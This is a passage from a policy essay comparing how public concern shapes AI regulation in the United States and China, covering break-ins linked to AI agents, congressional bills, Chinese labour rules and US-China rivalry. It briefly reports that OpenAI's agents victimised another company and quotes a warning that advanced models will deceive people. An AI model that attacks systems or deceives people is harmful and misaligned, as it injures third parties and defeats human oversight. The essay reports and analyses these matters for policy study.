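State laws can also put pressure on Congress. Nat Purser, of a research institute that wants audits for all frontier developers, told the Associated Press that she was more optimistic about federal rules than a year earlier because the public was more engaged and several states had begun passing laws aggressively.

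The gap between the states and Congress may widen. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report that Democrats won full control of six more states in November.

### How did Washington respond to the break-ins?

The federal government responded quickly to the break-ins, but with a voluntary accord rather than binding rules. On 29 September, eleven weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the accord with Trump and agreed to have internal and external auditors assess safety. Trump encouraged the industry to police itself, though the accord left open the possibility of later regulation. Because the accord is voluntary, it doesn't end the response lag.

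That day he also signed an executive order on AI that federal agencies do have to follow. It requires them to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, has opened an inquiry into AI companies. This could lead to penalties under existing laws, but it doesn't create a safety rule. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on the "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced on 4 October. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role, which means by about 1 February 2027. Its head is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the *Wall Street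 Journal*, as quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*

Most Americans had been worried about AI for three years before any of this happened, so worry alone can't explain the timing. The break-ins and the company heads' calls for slower development are better explanations. The approaching election may have mattered too, because an accord let the White House show it was doing something without imposing anything on the industry.

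By mid-September, before the election, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. The most prominent safety bill, the FRONTIER Act, was drafted before the break-ins. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had written a draft by 4 June, when Roll Call published *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They introduced the bill on 23 July, days after news of the break-in. It would require independent audits and incident reports. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The break-in gave Congress a new reason to consider a proposal that was already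 written, much as Kingdon's theory would predict.

If Congress took seventeen months, as it did after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, a law would arrive in December 2027.

Congress has acted about that quickly on an AI issue before. In October 2023 a classmate used AI to make fake nude images of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, and she and her mother campaigned for a law. The Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish such images and requires platforms to remove them, became law in May 2025, about nineteen months after the incident. But the campaign for it had an identifiable victim and faced hardly any organised opposition, and the House passed it by 409 votes to 2.

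### What has Congress done since the election?

Some members of Congress have described the election as an instruction from voters to regulate AI. Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive caucus in the House, called the result an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake", as Miller and colleagues reported. But Casar already supported regulation, having introduced a bill to ban superintelligence with Senator Bernie Sanders in September, and is using the election to persuade others. Members who had opposed regulation changing sides and citing voters as the reason would be better evidence of responsiveness.

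Even members of Congress who want to follow their voters may not know what those voters think. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes surveyed senior congressional staff in 2016 and found that many misjudged opinion in their own districts or states. Staff who relied more on business groups tended to make larger errors. The survey didn't cover AI, on which a well-funded industry now lobbies heavily.

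The clearest change since the election concerns pre-emption. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan announced that the bill would set a floor instead, so stricter state laws would survive. For example, if the federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, which it might have had to give up under the original approach. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes.

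Trahan made this change sixteen days after her party won the House, so the election was probably a major reason for it. Democrats will no longer need Republican votes to pass a bill there. But they seem to have won their majority more because of the cost of living than because of AI, so voters' anger about prices may protect New York's AI law.

Democrats will still need Republican votes for other measures. With 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, they will be 4 Senate votes short of overcoming a filibuster, and up to 11 senators and 31 representatives short of overriding a veto. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that hearings will come first and that many proposals may not become law before the 2028 elections. House Democrats have already asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, but the companies can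 refuse.

Congress is also arguing about who should be in charge of AI policy. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, hasn't ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it because they want to keep AI under their own committees. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen members from both parties, can help write bills but can't pass them.

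Other measures have moved faster. On 9 November, six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and protect households from data centres' energy costs. The vote was procedural and the bill dates from September, but 73 votes would be enough to override a veto. Congress may also restrict exports of advanced chips to China in its annual defence bill. Lawmakers are reacting to a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a suspected Chinese spy, and concern about losing control of AI has little to do with the proposal.

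### Are politicians ignoring the majority?

On one reading of this record, Congress has ignored what most people want. Large majorities favour independent safety standards even if these slow companies down, yet the White House accord is still voluntary. The administration has opposed binding safety rules and tried to weaken existing state laws. Campaign money from the industry gives legislators another reason to be cautious about regulating it.

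The other reading is that people want regulation in general but haven't agreed on a particular rule or what they would give up for it. The polls on SB 1047 support this, because the bill's popularity depended so much on how the pollster described it. Voters also disagree about whether to pause development, and few put AI among their top issues. The Associated Press reported in December that Congress, too, had no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law. Democrats are divided over licensing, liability and taxes.

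The second reading explains why Congress hasn't chosen among an outright ban, a licensing system and new liability rules, since a politician who picked one couldn't be sure that most voters supported it. But it doesn't explain why Congress hasn't passed even the mildest proposals, such as incident reporting. That requirement appears in the FRONTIER Act and in the plans of leading Senate Democrats, and California and New York already have it. It costs companies little, and few voters would be likely to object. The reluctance of Republican leaders and the White House explains Congress's inaction on incident reporting better than confusion among voters does.

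Five months after the first break-in, it is still early to say that policymakers have ignored the public, since many popular proposals are not adopted even within four years. The next Congress will provide a better test. The first reading will look right if Democrats bring a simple reporting bill to a vote and a filibuster or veto kills it while most voters support it, and the second will look right if support collapses once people hear what the bill would cost.

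## How does public concern become AI regulation in China?

Public anger has helped produce binding AI rules in China, most clearly for delivery riders, but it has achieved less where it conflicted with the government's plans for AI. Officials have so far responded to concern about lost jobs with a temporary freeze on new robotaxis, rulings under an existing labour law, and guidelines that set no general duties for companies. Scientists and Party leaders have set the direction of policy on the risk of losing control of AI, with little sign of public pressure.

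### Why would an unelected government respond?

Chinese officials don't have to win competitive elections, but they fear unrest. *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions* (Scanlon, 2026) describes a tacit bargain in which people accept one-party rule in exchange for rising living standards. If AI destroys jobs, the Party fails to keep its side, and it worries that people will turn to strikes, protests and online campaigns.

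Chinese censors generally spare criticism but delete calls to gather, which shows how much officials worry about people acting together. King, Pan and Roberts (2013) established this in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* by downloading millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before censors could delete them. They found that even vitriolic criticism of leaders and policies was no more likely to be deleted than other posts. When police arrested the artist Ai Weiwei in April 2011, posts about him surged and so did deletions, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media*.

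*Dilemma of Criticism* explains that other researchers think censors mainly suppress news that threatens the Party's legitimacy. If either view is right, a complaint about a technology company's algorithm is fairly safe.

In a 2016 study, Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu tested whether threats make local officials more helpful. They sent 2,103 county governments online requests for help getting a welfare benefit, with randomly varied wording. About a third of the counties that received the basic request replied. When the writer hinted that people might act together, or that he would complain to higher authorities, the reply rate rose by roughly 8 to 10 percentage points. Claiming to be a loyal, long-standing Party member made no clear difference.

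Officials also reply because they need people to keep giving them information. Greg Distelhorst and Yue Hou sent more than 1,200 realistic appeals to "mayor's mailboxes", which residents use to contact city leaders, and reported in 2017 that the mailboxes were about as responsive as similar services in democracies. They worked better in more developed places and in places with more social conflict. Their explanation is that a mayor who never answers stops getting letters. The mayor may then not learn that a factory owes its workers six months' wages until they block the road.

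Scanlon cites field experiments in which Chinese local governments answered 36% of queries and American ones 22%. But all these experiments involved individual requests to local officials, who can often satisfy them easily. A national rule that slows down AI would require a much bigger sacrifice from the government, so the government might be far less responsive to demands for one.

### How does a complaint become a rule?

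Sheehan describes Chinese AI policymaking as a "policy funnel" with four layers. Real-world conditions, such as a new technology, a scandal or a weak economy, first create a need for policy. Xi Jinping's priorities and Party ideology then determine whether leaders see a problem and which solutions they would accept. Academics, journalists, think tanks and company lobbyists argue over those solutions in what Sheehan calls the "world of ideas". Finally, Party and state bodies turn some of the proposals into rules. Public anger can start this process, or it can add a new demand to a rule that officials are already working on.

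In Kingdon's theory, a problem must also be paired with a workable proposal, but in China ideology can rule out even a well-developed one. Xi, for example, has warned against the "idleness-breeding trap of welfarism". The labour economist Cai Fang suggested in February 2026 that China explore a universal basic income because of AI, but the idea seems unlikely to make much progress while Xi holds that view.

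Xi doesn't seem to have managed the details of the early AI rules. Sheehan infers this partly from state media, which often describe Xi as directing other policies but didn't do so for these rules. Sheehan reached that conclusion in 2023, and top leaders may have become more involved since. He also built his model by working backwards from finished regulations, so it explains successful proposals better than failed ones.

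*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) describes the last stage, in which government bodies write the rules. A bureau of the Cyberspace Administration writes a draft, sometimes after consulting more than a hundred experts. Other bureaus comment on it, and then other ministries do. The administration then publishes the draft for companies and citizens to comment on, revises it, and sends it back to the ministries. Ministries that co-sign the final version can bargain for additions. The market regulator probably got a clause against monopolies into the 2021 algorithm rules this way.

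Officials can move much faster when they accept a rough first version of the rules. In August 2019 a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days, and people complained about the risks to privacy and the spread of false information. By November, the Cyberspace Administration and two other bodies had banned using deep learning to make "fake news" and required labels on fabricated video and audio. An analysis on the administration's website praised it for responding to the public's "urgent demands". But the rules were vague, and officials replaced them with more detailed ones in 2022.

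Companies have influenced the debate. In 2020 Tencent's research institute argued that the word "deepfake" stigmatised useful technology and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. Regulators adopted both the term and Tencent's broad definition of it, which covered AI-written text and image enhancement, so Tencent may have helped bring more of its own products under the rules.

### How did delivery riders get into an algorithm law?

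In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System". China had about 6 million delivery riders, and two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, controlled about 98% of the market. Their algorithms set such short delivery times that riders ran red lights and rode against traffic to avoid fines. *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) reports that the article got more than 3 million views on Weibo within a month.

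The companies responded the next day. Meituan gave riders eight minutes of "flexible time", while Ele.me let customers choose to wait five minutes longer. Many people complained that Ele.me was just passing the problem on to its customers.

The government took longer to act. In July 2021 seven agencies told the platforms to replace the "strictest algorithm" for delivery times with a "moderate" one. In August the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules on recommendation algorithms, with protections for workers whose schedules are set by software. It signed the final version with three other agencies on 31 December, about sixteen months after the article, and the rules took effect on 1 March 2022. Article 20 requires platforms to protect these workers' rights, including their rights to pay and rest.

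The dates and the text of the rules are public, but the evidence that the *Renwu* article led to Article 20 comes mainly from insiders. Advisers who worked on the regulation told Sheehan that the article and the outcry had prompted the worker protections. The documents fit their account. The July guidance also covered minimum incomes and insurance, both of which *Renwu* had raised, and riders' working conditions have no obvious connection to the Cyberspace Administration's usual job of controlling online content.

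The protections are vague, but they had some effect. An engineering manager at one of the platforms said changing the delivery algorithm became a top priority. Meituan says in a filing with the government that its algorithm calculates four delivery times and uses the longest. It is less clear that riders are much better off, and anecdotal evidence suggests their work is still gruelling and insecure.

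Police detained the leaders of riders' strikes for better treatment, and in early 2021 they arrested a prominent labour organiser shortly after a rider had set himself on fire over unpaid wages. Officials accepted the complaint and wrote a rule about it, but they did not accept workers organising independently, which fits King and colleagues' findings on censorship.

### What did Wuhan's robotaxis change?

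The robotaxi dispute is a harder test of public influence, because people were angry about a technology that the government wanted to spread.

In late June 2024 a taxi company in Wuhan published a letter about falling incomes. Most of it was about ride-hailing apps, but it also accused technology companies of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers. The technology company Baidu was then introducing robotaxis in the city. About two weeks later, one of them hit a jaywalking pedestrian, who wasn't seriously hurt, and the argument about jobs became a top trending topic on Chinese social media.

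Sheehan also heard an unconfirmed story that taxi drivers had gone on "strike" against the robotaxis by repeatedly hailing them and cancelling at the last minute, until the service was paralysed. He found no trace of this online. It could be a rumour or a misunderstanding, or censors could have removed the evidence. A strike would help explain why a brief online argument affected officials so much, since they fear collective action more than complaints.

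Officials reacted to public concern. Scanlon reports that for several months in the second half of 2024, the authorities stopped approving new Baidu robotaxis and the service's expansion to more cities. An industry representative also told her that Meituan had limited its use of autonomous delivery vehicles because the government wanted to protect couriers, though this claim rests on a single source. The official tone also softened. ChinaTalk notes that Xinhua had compared opponents of driverless cars to workers who smashed knitting machines, but state-affiliated media later began to treat fear of automation as a legitimate problem for the government to solve.

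Policy advisers seem to have become more worried about jobs as well. Sheehan asked about 12 influential people in Chinese AI policy to rank seven risks over the coming decade. In early 2024 they ranked AI's impact on jobs sixth. When he repeated the exercise in early 2026, it came second, almost level with misinformation. With so few people, a couple of different participants could change the order, and Sheehan calls the exercise "very unscientific". But official documents changed in the same direction.

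| Date | Document | Content on AI and jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Aug 2025 | AI Plus plan | Assess employment risks and favour uses of AI that create jobs |
| Sep 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Warning of a large fall in demand for traditional labour |
| Jan 2026 | Labour ministry announcement | Promise of a policy on AI and employment |
| Mar 2026 | Five-year plan | Commitment to address AI's impact on employment |
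| Jun 2026 | Five-year employment plan | No mass unemployment, as the minimum goal |
| Oct 2026 | State Council guidelines | Caution in labour-intensive industries, with notice and retraining for workers |

The State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) was mainly a plan to spread AI as fast as possible. It aimed for AI devices, agents and applications to reach more than 70% of society by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The employment plan, *实施就业优先战略“十五五”规划* (2026), covers jobs in general, not just those threatened by AI.

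The guidelines published on 23 October 2026 are the most direct response so far. The State Council asks local governments to be prudent about the "scope, intensity and pace" of AI deployment in labour-intensive industries, as translated by Sinification, a newsletter on Chinese policy debates. It encourages companies to create an "unemployment buffer period", in which they warn workers in advance and help them retrain or find other jobs. Rai (2026), in *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?*, adds that AI projects would need an assessment of their effects on employment if they are in sectors where companies need official permission to operate and where many jobs could be at risk.

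Sinification says that no body this authoritative has called so clearly for a slowdown before, though the government still strongly favours spreading AI. EFE's *China pide cautela al sustituir trabajadores por IA* (2026) reports that the guidelines contain no general obligations or deadlines for companies. Riders had a binding rule sixteen months after the *Renwu* article, while workers threatened by AI had only recommendations almost twenty-eight months after the Wuhan letter.

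The recommendations could still become binding. Regulators first required labels on fabricated video and audio in 2019, and a series of further rules and technical standards did not settle the details until autumn 2025. Assessments of AI's effects on jobs seem to be on a similar path. A few months after the AI Plus plan, a standards body published voluntary guidance for carrying them out. If the assessments take as long as the labels did, companies won't face detailed, binding requirements until about 2031.

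The public may have put jobs on the policy agenda, but others supplied the proposals. At the legislature's 2025 annual session, Liu Qingfeng, the head of the AI company iFlytek, suggested a grace period of 6 to 12 months for layoffs and a system to monitor jobs and give early warning of unemployment. The October guidelines contain milder versions of both. According to Stephen G.'s *China on AI Job Loss*, Lü Guoquan, a senior trade union official, pointed to a tougher measure, a ban on replacing more than 30% of the workers in any one position. The guidelines impose no such limit.

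It is hard to say how much of this would have happened without the Wuhan dispute. Several insiders independently told Sheehan that it had changed officials' thinking, which is better evidence than a single account. But officials had other good reasons to worry about jobs, and would have had them even if Wuhan's taxi drivers had not complained. 聯合新聞網's *AI搶飯碗！陸開發AI新職缺 管控失業* reports that unemployment among 16- to 24-year-olds who were not students was 18% in September 2026. AI had also become much better at office work since 2024.

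### Can a company dismiss someone because AI can do the job?

In December 2025 Beijing's labour bureau publicised the case of a technology company that had dismissed an employee after automating the job. Chinese law allows a company to end a contract if there is a "material change" in the circumstances under which it was signed, and the company argued that AI was such a change. The arbitrator disagreed, because the change must be unforeseeable and outside the company's control, like a natural disaster, and this company had chosen to adopt AI. The company had to pay 791,815 yuan, about $114,000.

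Scanlon calls this a court ruling, but Sheehan and Stephen G. describe it as labour arbitration, which is a separate procedure. In April 2026, a court in Hangzhou also rejected the argument that an employer can dismiss a worker just because AI can do the job more cheaply. ChinaTalk considers this the more important of the two decisions.

A Chinese ruling doesn't bind other courts the way an American precedent can. Its influence depends on whether the authorities publicise it. They named both of these rulings "representative cases", which show other courts and arbitrators how to handle similar disputes. A worker who sues may therefore test what the government wants as much as what the law requires.

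Neither decision needed a new law, so the arbitrator and the judges could have reached the same result even if nobody had been worried about AI. Public concern better explains why officials publicized the cases so much. State media reported that the Beijing case would give workers "peace of mind", which suggests that the publicity was partly meant to reassure people. But this is an inference from the coverage, and no insider has confirmed it.

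The decisions protect workers only if they complain. Many don't, partly because they fear that a record of arbitration will put off future employers. Companies can also let short contracts expire, hire through agencies or wait for people to leave. Users of Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, pointed out that a company that loses usually pays only what it already owed, so it may as well take the risk.

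Trade unions give workers little help. All legal unions belong to a state-run federation, which has about 300 million members on paper and must represent workers without confronting their managers. In August 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *Laid off for a bot, China’s workers face an AI jobs squeeze* described a programmer in Beijing whose boss asked him whether AI could soon replace human coders. Two weeks later he was laid off with about 160 colleagues. His dismissal may have been lawful, since a company can cut jobs for other reasons, but it shows how little the earlier case guarantees. Sheehan guesses that the authorities want to slow layoffs and gain some time, not prevent them permanently.

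### Who wanted rules on AI companions?

China's rules on AI companions took effect on 15 July 2026 and limit how minors can use these chatbots. The process began in June 2025, when Shanghai regulators disciplined the companion service Dream Island over its bots' sexual content. Courts also handled cases about AI pornography and the unauthorised use of people's likenesses, and state media turned from promoting companions to emphasising child protection. The Cyberspace Administration published draft rules in December 2025.

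ChinaTalk uses this as an example of public concerns reaching the government, but it doesn't identify an outcry like those over riders and robotaxis. Parents may well have complained, but Chinese regulators have removed sexual content from the internet for years and would probably have acted against Dream Island anyway. About thirteen months passed between the action against Dream Island and the start of the rules, but this isn't a response lag in the usual sense, because no clear event aroused the public.

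Officials also had less to lose than in the robotaxi dispute, because they can keep children away from romantic chatbots without slowing the spread of AI through factories and offices.

### Who leads policy on loss of control?

Chinese leaders were talking about keeping AI under control long before the break-ins of 2026. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Party's senior leadership, that China needed systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable" (quoted in Cai 2025, *引领人工智能创造更多更高质量就业*). On 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he repeated almost the same list and called for measures to "forestall loss of control". News of the break-in at Hugging Face had only just come out, but a Chinese public reaction to it can't have been the reason for the list, which was already more than a year old.

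The Shanghai speech appears in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements on AI risk. MIRI, an American research institute, wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, so it had a reason to pick encouraging quotes. Several of the statements also come from the United Nations or Davos, where officials may have been addressing foreign governments more than Chinese companies. Xi's remarks to the Politburo are better evidence of what Chinese leaders tell each other.

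Much of the case for taking the risk seriously has come from scientists. Two of them help lead China's AI safety institute, CnAISDA. The computer scientist Andrew Yao has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction, and he signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments.

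Experts can also influence policy through little-known technical committees. In 2019 the Cyberspace Administration asked an industry alliance to form a committee on AI and online content. Its work on deepfakes and recommendation algorithms foreshadowed the rules that followed. In September 2023 the same alliance set up a committee on AI safety and security under the same director, Shi Lin. If the pattern repeats, rules on dangerous models could emerge from this committee without any public outcry.

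Public pressure over the risk of losing control of AI is hard to find in China. Surveys have barely covered the issue, and there is no large protest movement. When people queued to install the AI agent OpenClaw, the security concerns came from officials. Even among Sheehan's policy advisers, jobs and misinformation ranked far above the other listed risks, including catastrophic risk.

Expert-led policy lets officials act before an accident happens, but few people will complain if they do nothing. Xi's speeches don't impose specific duties on AI developers, and officials have a more immediate reason to act when taxi drivers fear losing their jobs than when scientists worry about risks to humanity.

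### Do officials just use public anger as an excuse?

The riders' case partly supports the sceptical view that Chinese officials first decide what they want and then allow people to be angry about it. The *People's Daily* began attacking algorithm-driven news in December 2016, after the founder of the news app Toutiao rejected the idea that it needed an editor-in-chief. By 2019 a technical committee was working on requirements for recommendation algorithms, and in December 2020 the Party's Central Committee called for regulation. Officials were also about to start a campaign against large technology companies, in which they would fine Meituan $530 million. Sheehan and Du think the *Renwu* article might have been considered too inflammatory a few years earlier.

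Advisers who worked on the algorithm rules say that public outcry prompted the protections for riders' working conditions. Rules on algorithms were coming anyway, and officials had little reason to protect Meituan from criticism, but neither fact explains why the rules covered working conditions. A sceptic of the advisers' account would have to show that officials were already planning these protections before September 2020.

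The robotaxi dispute fits the sceptical view less well, because the government was promoting the technology that people were angry about. The table compares the four cases.

| Case | Did officials already want to act? | What public anger seems to have added | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery riders | Yes on algorithms, apparently not on working conditions | Article 20 | Drafting advisers, supported by documents |
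| Robotaxis and jobs | No, they wanted faster adoption | A temporary freeze and more attention to jobs | Several insiders, with some support from documents |
| Dismissal rulings | The law already existed | Publicity for the rulings | Inference from state media |
| AI companions | Probably | Unclear | No insider account |

All four cases fit a weaker version of the sceptical view, in which officials respond more fully to public anger when they give up little by doing so. The cost of protecting riders fell mostly on two companies that were already out of favour, while a binding limit on automation could hold back the whole AI Plus plan.

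The insiders' accounts may also be unreliable. Advisers may want to portray the government as attentive to ordinary people, and they may remember a dramatic article better than months of meetings. Those who speak to a foreign researcher may not be typical. The documents can't settle the question, because Chinese ministries rarely publish their reasons for adding a particular clause.

Many other outcries may have led to nothing, and censors could have ended some of them before anyone abroad noticed, so the four cases can't show how often public anger leads to regulation in China. Researchers could collect surges of complaints about AI on Weibo, including posts that censors later deleted, and check which ones led to a rule within two years. If the sceptic is right, nearly all the complaints that led to rules will be about things officials were already planning to restrict.

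## Does rivalry between the two countries weaken public pressure?

Rivalry gives both governments a reason to resist limits on AI, and their agreements so far are modest. Rivalry has less effect on American voters, who mostly want to stay ahead of China but tend to choose safety when pollsters make them choose between the two. During the Cold War, public fear helped bring about two treaties that limited the nuclear arms race, but both took years and depended on leaders who had other reasons to sign.

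### How does the race argument work?

If one government slows AI development alone, its rival may take the lead. The Los Angeles Times reported that President Trump has resisted slowing down for this reason. Xi Jinping doesn't usually talk about winning a race, but Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* quotes him urging China to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who argues that lenient rules may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. Lenient rules in one country then become a reason for leniency in the other.

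The table shows the logic with invented scores for the United States, where higher is better. China's scores mirror them.

| United States | China | US score if AI is safe | US score if AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 2 | 2 |
| Races | Holds back | 3 | 1 |
| Holds back | Races | 0 | −2 |
| Races | Races | 1 | −3 |

If AI is safe, the United States scores one point more by racing than by holding back, whatever China does. The same is true for China, so both race and score 1, although each would score 2 if both held back. An agreement that each side could check would solve this problem. The race argument therefore counts against one country slowing down alone, but not against limits that apply to both.

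The last column assumes that each country that races takes 2 points from both countries, because its AI might escape control. Under this assumption, the United States does better by holding back even if China doesn't. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly argues that self-interest could lead rival states to a moratorium on superintelligence, because the more harm leaders expect from uncontrolled AI, the more room they have to cooperate. Public concern could matter by changing how dangerous leaders think AI is. The break-in at Hugging Face also supports the point that unsafe AI threatens its maker's own country, since the first known victim of OpenAI's agents was another American company.

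But a leader who thinks the danger is small, or that the benefits of winning are enormous, will still want to race. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that American companies' lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Checking compliance is also difficult. A satellite can photograph a large data centre but can't show what its computers are doing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China each use their own intelligence agencies to monitor the other, under rules borrowed from nuclear treaties, and that whistleblowers receive protection and asylum. The two countries may also negotiate unequal limits. *Mechanisms to Verify International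 Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical future in which the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips and China threatens war unless the Americans slow down, so inspectors mostly monitor the United States. American voters might find that much harder to accept than limits on both sides.

### Do Americans want to win the race?

In June 2026, 43% of Americans said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in developing AI, 34% said somewhat important and 22% said not too or not at all important. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports these figures from a survey of 3,488 adults. Republicans (54%) were more likely than Democrats (34%) to rate it extremely or very important, as were people aged 65 and over (56%) compared with those under 30 (26%).

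In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, and far more said it about keeping AI under human control.

Politicians who make the race argument usually say that the United States has a lead to protect. Yet only 12% of Pew's respondents thought the United States was ahead, while 36% thought China was and 33% weren't sure. People who think China is ahead might want to catch up, or they might see less to lose by slowing down.

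Several pollsters have asked people to choose between caution and speed. In Fox News' December 2025 poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. That wording makes caution sound as if it has no drawbacks. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026) describes a harder test, which asked 2,702 registered voters to consider that stricter rules might give China the lead. A majority still chose stricter rules, and more Republicans favoured than opposed them.

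Some other evidence comes from groups with a position to promote. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports a June 2024 finding from the AI Policy Institute, which wants more caution. It found that 50% of voters would use America's lead to stop any country from building powerful AI, while 23% would build it as fast as possible to beat China. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* describes an earlier poll for the institute that worded the "better us than China" argument in five ways, and most respondents rejected each version. But America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, found that a plurality considered Chinese leadership in AI a greater risk to American safety than rapid development at home. It concluded that mentioning China can soften support for restrictions, though rapid development remained a minority position.

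In September, CBS News found that most Americans wanted AI development to slow down but also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. The two views are compatible if China slows down even more. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an AI Policy Institute survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported restricting exports of AI software and hardware to adversaries. Many voters may want to reconcile safety with competition by holding China back rather than negotiating with it.

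There is less evidence on whether Americans would support a treaty with China. In the institute's survey, 55% supported international coordination on standards and 26% opposed it, but the question was about working with allies. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, found that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. Some of those supporters may have assumed that China would pause too.

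No published experiment seems to have asked one random group about an American AI pause and another about a pause that also binds China. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an older experiment that tested different messages about an arms race between the two countries, and concludes that communicating the danger requires explaining the trade-offs between policies.

### Does rivalry affect opinion in China?

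*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States. The public in both rival countries therefore wants regulation, although the two governments may mean very different things by it.

In a 2024 survey, students at Tsinghua and Peking universities leaned towards the view that safe AI requires cooperation between the two countries, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI*. But many will have met foreign researchers or hope to study abroad, so they may favour cooperation more than most people in China do.

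An experiment on privacy suggests that rivalry can weaken caution. In *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China*, researchers reminded randomly chosen internet users of the technological conflict with the United States, which made them more willing to share personal data. People might accept other risks from AI for the same patriotic reason, though sharing data is a much smaller sacrifice than accepting a risk of losing control of AI.

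### Did fear of fallout produce the test ban?

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as expected, and radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 crew members fell ill, and the radio operator died that September. More than 30 million people in Japan signed petitions against nuclear weapons. In the United States, protest grew later in the decade as scientists found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, in milk and children's teeth.

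In 1954, most Americans still wanted hydrogen bomb tests to continue. By 1957, more than 60% told Gallup that the United States should stop testing if every other country did. Opinion had probably changed, but the condition that other countries stop as well surely increased support.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty came into force in October 1963, nine years and seven months after Castle Bravo. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives public protest much of the credit, and there is evidence that leaders felt the pressure. When advisers opposed a halt to testing in 1958, President Eisenhower told them that world opinion was more powerful than the new weapons. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing later that year, but the Soviet Union started again in 1961 and the others followed.

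Public pressure alone can't explain why the treaty came in 1963. The Cuban missile crisis had brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war the previous October, and both wanted to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. The historian Marc Trachtenberg sees the treaty as part of a wider settlement that kept West Germany from getting nuclear weapons of its own. China refused to sign and tested its first bomb a year later.

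The treaty also left out underground tests, partly because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. The United States wanted seven a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered three. Tests in the atmosphere, by contrast, were easy to detect from abroad. Both countries kept testing underground, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Protest declined anyway, much as Wlezien's thermostatic model would predict, because the treaty had dealt with the fallout that frightened people most. An AI treaty could have the same fault if it banned whatever is easiest to detect and allowed the most dangerous work to continue.

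### Did the nuclear freeze campaign lead to the 1987 missile treaty?

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms-control researcher, proposed a freeze in which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Her campaign grew quickly. About a million people marched in New York on 12 June 1982, and that November voters approved measures in eight of the nine states that voted on a freeze. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution for a freeze in May 1983. Polls usually found that about seven in ten Americans supported a freeze, but support fell sharply when pollsters suggested that the Soviet Union could cheat.

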